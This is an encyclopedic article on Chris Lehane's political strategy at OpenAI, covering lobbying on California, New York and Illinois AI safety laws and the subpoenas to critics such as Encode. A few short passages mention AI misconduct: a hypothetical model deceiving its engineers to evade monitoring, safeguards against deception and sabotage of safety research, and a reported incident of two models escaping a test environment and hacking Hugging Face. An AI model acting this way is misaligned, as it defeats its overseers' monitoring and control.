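# OpenAI's political operation under Chris Lehane and its critics among AI safety advocates

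## Who Chris Lehane is and how OpenAI's politics changed

Chris Lehane (born 1967) is an American political strategist and the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He has led the company's dealings with legislators, regulators and foreign governments since August 2024. He previously worked in Democratic politics, at the home-rental company Airbnb and in the cryptocurrency industry. In January 2026 he also took charge of OpenAI's communications. Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, reported that Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, would take over communications in early December under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder.

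OpenAI's political activity has grown under Lehane. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, reports that the company spent just under $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025, his first full year. AI safety advocates, who campaign for precautions against serious harm from advanced AI, accuse OpenAI of weakening state safety bills and using subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to intimidate nonprofits. They also say it benefits from a super PAC it disowns. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. OpenAI denies or disputes each charge.

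The fullest account of Lehane's time at OpenAI is *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, by the journalist Issie Lapowsky in the AI news publication Transformer. Lapowsky drew on 18 sources, many of them anonymous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has funded both Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Encode, one of OpenAI's main critics. Lapowsky discloses this funding in the article.

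### Career before OpenAI

Lehane studied at Amherst College and Harvard Law School and worked in the Clinton White House as a lawyer and spokesman. He and a colleague, Mark Fabiani, handled the response to investigations of the Clintons, including the inquiry into the couple's Whitewater real-estate investment. The work earned the two men the nickname "Masters of Disaster." According to the Revolving Door Project's profile, they gave reporters so many documents about Whitewater that a compelling story against Clinton would be hard to extract. The phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy," which Hillary Clinton later made famous, came from a 1995 memo by Lehane.

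Lehane was Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign and then opened a consultancy with Fabiani. Its clients included Goldman Sachs and the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Lehane also worked for labor unions, and in 2010 he was a lead strategist in the campaign that defeated an oil industry ballot measure against California's climate law.

Airbnb hired Lehane in 2015, when San Francisco was about to vote on Proposition F, a measure to restrict short-term rentals. He spent heavily to mobilize the company's hosts and customers, pressured city politicians, and offered tax agreements to those who still had doubts. In Boston, Airbnb emailed its customers to urge them to write to City Hall against rental limits that Michelle Wu, then a city councilor, had proposed.

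Lehane moved to Haun Ventures, a crypto investment firm, in 2022. He joined an advisory council at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2023 and its board in July 2024. During this period he helped set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. According to The Argument, Fairshake ran ads in primaries and general elections against politicians who opposed cryptocurrency, or in support of their opponents. A former Coinbase employee told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection," as reported in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). The ads were not meant to persuade voters about crypto. A legislator who saw a colleague lose had reason to be careful, even if Fairshake never spent money in that legislator's own race. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Lapowsky that crypto had been close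 to extinction in the United States until Lehane helped turn Washington around. Leading the Future, the super PAC now at issue between OpenAI and its critics, follows the same model.

### His stated method

In 2012 Lehane, Fabiani and the filmmaker Bill Guttentag published *Masters of Disaster*, a book of ten "commandments" for people and companies in a crisis. The first is full disclosure. Throughline Group's *The Ten Commandments Of Damage Control* (2013) excerpts the book's warning that "everything that can come out, will come out" and that revelations emerging slowly do most of the lasting damage. Fortune (2014) summarized the rule as telling the whole story at once. Other commandments concern discipline and admitting what one does not yet know.

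The later commandments concern the opponent. In Elevate Society's chapter list for *Masters of Disaster*, the seventh is "Respond with Overwhelming Force" and the tenth is "They Dissemble, You Destroy." The system combines candor about one's own faults with hard counterattacks, though the tenth, as worded, reserves destruction for opponents who mislead.

Lehane explained the counterattack in a talk at Amherst College that Lapowsky quotes. He said a person under attack must make the attackers' agenda public and show that the people behind it have motives of their own. Critics should not be able to take shots "without having to pay some type of price," which he said meant "at least" public exposure of who they are, why they are acting and how they stand to benefit. When the interviewer summarized this as "You fight back and you make it hurt," Lehane answered, "That's exactly right."

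Exposing an opponent's backers is ordinary politics, and OpenAI's critics do it too when they trace Brockman's donations. It becomes more contentious when a large company with lawyers asks a nonprofit with a handful of staff about its funding, as in the dispute over the subpoenas.

### OpenAI's change of stance

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for regulation. He proposed independent audits and a federal agency to license developers of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive who then led OpenAI's policy work, sat behind him. Her team spent much of its effort explaining the technology to policymakers and winning their goodwill. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, but had never worked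 directly with Lehane and so could not compare the two.

That November OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. Lehane advised him during the crisis as a consultant. According to a New Yorker article on Altman, in a copy shared on Readwise, Lehane was at Altman's San Francisco house, sometimes for hours a day, in what Altman called a "sort of government-in-exile." Lehane told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, that he had already got to know Altman slightly when he worked at Airbnb and had offered him advice after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

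Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. By August he was vice president of global policy, replacing Makanju. A former employee told Lapowsky that the company had moved Makanju to a less prominent role against her will; OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The company's harder line toward regulation began before the handover. OpenAI says it had already come out against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, when Lehane officially took the policy job.

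By March 2025 Lehane was stating the new message explicitly. He told Axios that there was a global "vibe shift" and that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." OpenAI was then asking the White House for preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. Lehane proposed that developers voluntarily submit models for testing at a federal institute in return for protection from liability under the state laws. Altman's 2023 plan, by contrast, would have required government permission to build such models.

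OpenAI's position has since changed again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September for mandatory national safety requirements for the few frontier laboratories. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that he acknowledged OpenAI had previously declined to back. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that the company also made three senior hires in the states that month to support what Lehane calls "reverse federalism," the pursuit of matching laws in large states.

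### Staff departures

In October 2024 The New Yorker published Duhigg's long profile of Lehane. A former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky that some staff had known little of Lehane's history, were stunned by it, and asked why the company employed him. The same person said Lehane's growing influence was part of why some safety-focused staff left.

That claim rests on one anonymous source, and the researchers who publicly explained their departures gave different reasons. Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 and wrote that constraints on publishing "have become too much." Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. His complaint is closest to the former employee's because it concerns corporate politics influencing research. Neither Brundage's nor Cunningham's departure is evidence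 of anything Lehane personally did.

OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois would not discuss individual departures. She told Lapowsky that the company relies on technical input when forming policy positions, defended the economic team's "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former Biden administration economist, as chief economist. Lehane had addressed departures more broadly in the 2024 interview with Albergotti, saying that OpenAI had grown from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in a year, so the exodus "has been in and not out." The company did grow, but that doesn't show whether the people who left had good reason to.

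### The critics

Encode is a small AI policy nonprofit. It supported SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for developers of the most capable AI models, and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one of the subpoenas. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' conduct. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, sat on the OpenAI board that removed Altman. Several former OpenAI employees have also spoken out, some under their own names.

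The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) follows OpenAI in a newsletter. In *OpenAI #16*, his verdict on the company's 2026 proposal for a "new deal" on AI was "No deal." He was equally brief about Altman's trustworthiness.

These critics complain that OpenAI's conduct doesn't match its public statements. They say the company claims to support safety rules but works to weaken the bills that contain them, and makes life difficult for people who point this out. When Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53," Calvin replied that he had laughed out loud. The critics sometimes give OpenAI credit. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed an Illinois bill with mandatory outside audits.

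### Lehane's case

Lehane compares AI to electricity. He told Axios (2026) in May that OpenAI wants to provide cheap and abundant intelligence so that "not just the few, but the many" can build with it. If AI is a utility like electricity, the public benefits from wide access, and rules that slow its spread also do harm. He also argued that politics could crush AI companies unless they share the wealth they create, and cited Alaska's payments to residents from oil and gas revenue as a model.

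In *Special Edition*, a January 2026 essay of advice to election candidates, Lehane proposed that every American have guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI before 2030. He suggested a new kind of corporation in which the public would own roughly a third, and called for age verification and a ban on companion chatbots for children. Competition with China is a recurring theme of the essay. By his figures, China added about 440 gigawatts of energy capacity in 2024 and the United States added about 50, and he concluded that America needs massive investment in power and data centers. In 2024 he had described the contest to Albergotti as one between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI," and said other countries would have to choose which to build on.

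Lehane presents all this as a "third path" between accelerationists, who trust the market to sort everything out, and "doomer elites," who want a small establishment to control the technology. He used the same framing in a November 2026 memo on the next presidential race. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported polling from the memo in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development, including 53% who wanted stronger safeguards, and 24% favored a pause. The middle position is evidently popular, but it is not clear that his critics stand outside it. Encode advocated a transparency law in 2025, and Altman himself made the best-known proposal to put AI development under government license.

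In an April 2026 interview with the San Francisco Standard, Lehane called part of the public discussion of AI "not necessarily responsible" and warned that such ideas "do have consequences." The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*, reported that authorities found a manifesto in which the suspect warned of human extinction through AI and threatened murder. Lehane said the "doomers" had a "very negative and dark view of humanity," but he also faulted the optimists for promising everyone a beachside home and said the industry had to explain AI's benefits better.

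The manifesto gives his warning some support because it connects fear of extinction to an alleged attack, but it does not show that any particular advocate spoke irresponsibly. Gizmodo objected that AI executives had spread the same fears when they were asking Congress for regulation and were now telling everyone else to calm down. Lehane's own tone had changed by September, when he approvingly quoted OpenAI's chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" over AI that can improve itself.

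### The problem of attribution

Much of the criticism of Lehane relies on inferring that he was behind OpenAI's aggressive actions because they resemble his earlier work. Lapowsky acknowledges that it is often hard to know what role, if any, he played in a given tactic. For example, in the lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, OpenAI's lawyers asked for the guest lists and eulogies from his memorial service. The family's attorney, Jay Edelson, said the requests read like opposition research, which Lehane used to do, but conceded that he had no evidence of Lehane's involvement. OpenAI says Lehane has no part in its legal strategy in the case.

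OpenAI has, however, confirmed Lehane's role in a dispute over a California ballot measure. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, proposed a measure on AI and children in fall 2025, and OpenAI later introduced a less extensive rival. Common Sense called the rival a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo" before the two sides agreed on a joint text. Bourgeois told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to introduce OpenAI's measure, out of urgency about protecting children.

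Other executives make political decisions at OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. Since July 2026 a second policy group has reported to Kwon, according to the Revolving Door Project. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, heads the group. He told Axios that he would work on frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Brockman gives money to political committees, and OpenAI describes at least his $25 million donation to Trump's super PAC as personal. Lehane says he gave his advice to candidates in a personal capacity too, though it appeared in an OpenAI newsletter.

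Sources also differ in how much they attribute to Lehane. The Revolving Door Project says he set up the super PAC Leading the Future as one of his first acts at OpenAI, while Lapowsky writes only that it was created with his input. His role in state legislation is easier to trace because he has often stated the company's position under his own name.

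## OpenAI's lobbying on state AI safety laws

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI lobbied on all three laws, and before that on a California bill that failed.

### SB 1047

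Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to test some models for safety before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies argued that it would chill the state's AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also reportedly paused a San Francisco office expansion while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. The company declined to discuss its office plans with Lapowsky. Newsom vetoed the bill.

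Some longtime OpenAI staff considered SB 1047 fairly mild. In early September 2024, a group of them signed an open letter to Newsom supporting it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wished. A former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team had become "just like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported."

OpenAI says its opposition predates Lehane's policy role, so it is hard to treat as his idea. He may still have contributed to it, since he was already a vice president at the company and was promoted before Newsom made his decision.

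### The request for preemption

On March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan, including a request for federal preemption of state AI laws. The request sought relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills then before state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff," which he expected to be much worse than federal review. Fortune (2025) also quotes his argument that "overly burdensome state laws" on American companies would benefit China.

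The figure of 781 included AI bills of every kind, such as those on deepfakes and biased algorithms. It is a poor measure of the burden of frontier safety rules, which only a few states were writing.

Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House also sought a moratorium on state AI laws that year. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress on how to achieve it. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) read the post as a strong hint that the company favored the moratorium, although Lehane did not explicitly endorse it.

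### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relied on disclosure. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
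- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes the company's risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
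- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, but employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower protections. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards to use, but the law penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework.

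### The letter to Newsom

On August 11, 2025, while the legislature was debating SB 53, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Without naming the bill, he asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The EU code is a set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with European AI law. OpenAI expected to qualify on both grounds because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models.

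Lehane argued that the code already contained many of the requirements California was considering, and that no state could match federal testers' national security expertise and access to sensitive information. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. That point has little force against SB 53, because the law's developer duties apply only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold, and most of those duties apply only once a company's revenue passes $500 million.

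An example shows how much the clause would have changed. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue and a CAISI testing agreement releases a new frontier model without publishing any summary of its risk assessments. A month later, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them in normal use to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the company tells no one.

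This developer has violated SB 53 twice, by failing to publish and by failing to report the incident within 15 days. The attorney general could seek up to $2 million. Under Lehane's clause, the developer would count as compliant because it had an agreement with CAISI. California could not penalize either failure, even if the agreement did not cover public reports or incidents. OpenAI's policy agenda, published the following June, calls its agreement with CAISI voluntary (OpenAI 2026). A developer that had signed the European code would still have had commitments similar to some of California's, but California could not have enforced them.

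The enacted law's provision is much narrower. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow those federal rules instead, but breaking them also violates the state law. All the developer's other duties under the state law remain. Neither a company's private agreement with an agency nor the European code qualifies. The developer in the example would still face both penalties.

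Other late changes did favor developers. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed the definition of some safety incidents to cases of actual harm. The amendments also made assessments of internally used models confidential. The analysis does not attribute these changes to OpenAI, one of several companies with an interest in the bill.

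### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

After Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. According to The Decoder, Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards." Encode's Nathan Calvin disagreed, arguing that the clause in the letter could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the bill's key requirements. Calvin waited until the bill was law to say so because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow it, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. By then OpenAI had also subpoenaed his communications about SB 53.

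Kwon's statement is accurate if opposing a bill means asking lawmakers to reject it, since Lehane did not ask for that in his letter. But "harmonization" understates the effect of a clause that would have let a company satisfy the state's requirements by signing a different agreement. Calvin's description of that effect is closer to the text. The law would still have applied to developers without a qualifying agreement, but OpenAI had one, and any other large developer could have obtained the same exemption by signing the European code.

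The phrase "worked to improve" is harder to defend. Lehane could reasonably regard less duplication as an improvement, but the main change he is known to have requested would have reduced what the state could enforce against OpenAI. By September 2026 Lehane was writing that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but The Next Web reports that the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Calvin called a similar line in an August post "a little funny."

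### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety commitments. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them.

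OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two admissions that weaken this defense. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Calvin replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

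The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the allegation unresolved. If California had adopted the clause in Lehane's letter, OpenAI's agreement with CAISI would have been enough to comply with SB 53, and the Midas Project would have had no violation to allege.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The super PAC Leading the Future later opposed the bill's lead sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill extensively to make it resemble California's SB 53 and signed it in December. Like SB 53, it requires transparency and incident reporting from developers. It has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither state requires independent audits.

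Lehane praised Hochul for "harmonizing" the two laws. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the New York bill, largely by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's. Lehane's own account supports part of that claim, though he did not use the word "weakened." He told Politico that the final decision ends up with governors' offices, and that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors, who were sensitive to the risk that strict rules would cost their states AI business.

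Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions, calling it "a slap in the face" to the many people who had worked on California's laws. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico. Lehane also has a professional reason to advertise his influence. His statements are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the governors but weaker evidence that its lobbying decided the outcome.

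### Two bills in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI first backed a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and in the following weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The timing suggests that staff pressure mattered, though OpenAI had other reasons to change its position. Lehane told Politico that fairly strong safety rules could help slow or reverse growing public opposition to AI.

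SB 315 takes most of its structure from the California and New York laws, but it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

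Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to leave out the audits, as the other two states had. He told Politico that the company's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard," while its approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset." The endorsement is the clearest case of OpenAI accepting more regulation than it had to, since it could have cited two large states as precedent for a law without audits. It came after the company had sought a liability shield in Illinois.

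### From preemption to reverse federalism

By the spring of 2026, the industry's push for Congress to override state AI laws was failing, and states kept passing them. Lehane responded with reverse federalism, in which matching state laws could create a national standard without Congress. He told Politico that regulation in California, New York and Illinois was coming anyway and that the question was "what kind." Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a developer could hardly avoid rules that all three shared.

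In its June 2026 agenda, OpenAI still supported preempting state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In March 2025, Lehane had offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption. The June agenda instead called for a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

In July, Lehane (2026) made the case for the new approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted states to agree on published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits, and to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. If each state added its own provisions, he wrote, "policy creep" would produce a patchwork that was hard to enforce and diverted developers' resources from safety. This concern has some merit, because a company that has to describe the same risk assessment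 in several incompatible formats spends effort on paperwork without making its models safer.

Critics accept that matching laws are convenient but object to how little they demand. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If OpenAI helps set a low standard in one state and then urges other states to match it, it can oppose stricter laws as inconsistent. Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the tech industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

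OpenAI accepted a higher standard in Illinois and then included audits in the model for other states, which complicates the critics' argument. Audits have limits, though, because under SB 315 the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and with a framework the developer writes itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, its AI safety law. The previous month, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for such behavior during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Calvin welcomed the request, writing that it was useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release.

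In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that costly monitoring rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, but that they might still be necessary. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that some of the companies now requesting regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws. He wrote that "you can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

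The request came in the last days of the legislative session. The four California bills that Lehane endorsed on September 9 concerned outside assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and gene synthesis, and did not include the amendment to SB 53.

### Lobbying spending

OpenAI's reported spending on state lobbying is modest. The Revolving Door Project counted over $300,000 in California for the 2025–2026 legislative cycle and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. In Illinois, the company had registered and hired a lobbying firm, Zephyr Government Strategies, but had reported no spending by July 2026. Its federal spending is far higher and still rising. It reached a record $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than a third of the total for all of 2025. Disclosed spending is a poor measure of OpenAI's influence on the state laws, since Lehane attributes much of the company's success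 to its dealings with governors.

### Child safety

OpenAI's joint ballot measure with Common Sense Media would require age checks and other safeguards for children. Critics had said OpenAI's original rival measure was meant to defeat both proposals by making the contest expensive and confusing. OpenAI also endorsed SB 1119, a chatbot bill that it said built on its earlier youth safety proposals. Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 as "Adam's Law," named after Adam Raine.

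Ann O'Leary, a vice president of global policy at OpenAI and Newsom's former chief of staff, worked with the bill's authors. Forlini reported that the talks were sometimes tense and that OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved." The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and emotional manipulation. OpenAI supported this new liability in California a few months after backing a liability shield in Illinois, although the two bills dealt with different harms.

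### The 2028 memo

On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Politico published a memo by Lehane titled "2028: The AI Election." He predicted that AI would be the leading issue of the next presidential race and compared the moment to 1932, when Franklin D. Roosevelt won office and went on to create the New Deal. He wrote that candidates would need answers on five subjects: safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China.

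He warned most sharply about data centers, writing that Democratic candidates might raise their hands for a construction moratorium at an early campaign event and that six months later the United States could lose its lead to China for lack of computing power. He said such a pledge "could well be the 2028 version of the 2002 vote" for war in Iraq.

Lehane now accepts some restraint on AI development. In the memo he criticized people who would let the technology advance "without speed limits," and Stanciuc reported that OpenAI was preparing a campaign for such limits. Lehane had told the Guardian in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected a chance to pass one in early 2027, when the new Congress takes office.

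## The subpoenas to Encode and other nonprofit critics

In August 2025, the month Lehane wrote to Newsom about SB 53, OpenAI's lawyers demanded that Encode, which supported SB 53, hand over its communications about the bill. They made the demand in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June and sued again in federal court in August. In November he asked the court for an injunction to stop the restructuring while the case continued.

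Encode supported that request in December with an amicus brief, a filing in which someone who is not a party to a case offers the court arguments. *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) and the attached brief argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to develop AI safely for the public's benefit, and that the directors of the planned for-profit company would owe the public no such duty. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI first, and Encode doubted that a company with investors to repay could keep that promise. Encode's lawyers stated that nobody except Encode or its counsel had paid for the brief. Encode (2024) announced that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, was among its supporters.

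Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on March 4, 2025. The rest of Musk's suit continued, and on April 9 OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation." OpenAI listed press attacks, social media posts, a demand for company records, lawsuits and a "sham bid." The bid was a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which Musk's lawyer had sent in February for a group of investors. OpenAI said the offer came with no evidence of financing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI later told the court Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the bid, but that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. In August, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims.

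The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to seek evidence about Musk's conduct through discovery, the stage at which parties can demand documents from each other and from outsiders. OpenAI's summary of his campaign did not list funding nonprofits, but secretly funding the company's critics would have fitted the accusation.

### Calvin's account

OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to Nathan Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin told Field (2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*) that he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

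The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September. At that point they seemed to demand only documents about links to Musk and Zuckerberg, and Calvin said none existed. Ann O'Leary, then an attorney for OpenAI, said its critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Some of OpenAI's suspicions rested on little evidence. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), another critic, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's former name.

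In September, Calvin said OpenAI was in a "paranoid bubble" and saw its enemies everywhere, according to Futurism. On October 10, eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53, he published a harsher account on X. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and had used the Musk case as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics. This was a different accusation, since a company that sincerely believes Musk is behind its critics is not using him as an excuse. Calvin had known the subpoena's contents since August, so they do not explain the change, but he had held back while the bill was pending.

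OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied the same day that there was "quite a lot more to the story." He said the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor to deliver the subpoena, and that sheriff's deputies often work part-time as process servers. Relying on what OpenAI had been told, he said the server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise." Even if the call took place, it would address only the complaint about the visit, and Calvin objected mainly to the documents OpenAI wanted.

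### The nine requests

Kwon posted the list of requests so that people could judge it for themselves, and thezvi transcribed it in *OpenAI #15*. The list refers to "You" and "ENCODE" separately, which suggests that it comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally.

| No. | Documents OpenAI wanted | Required connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of involvement in founding Encode | Musk, his companies or his associates |
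| 2 | Records of involvement in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| 4 | Records of donations, loans or investments | Musk or his companies |
| 5 | Records identifying every funder, with amounts and dates | None |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it | None |
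| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | None |
| 8 | Records of involvement in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Musk or his companies |
| 9 | All documents on the February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | A bid for OpenAI or its assets |

Most of these requests follow from the counterclaims. Even thezvi, a severe critic of the subpoenas, did not fault OpenAI for the fourth. The second and third go somewhat further because they include the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. They would cover Encode's ordinary correspondence with the institute about OpenAI, even if Musk had no part in it.

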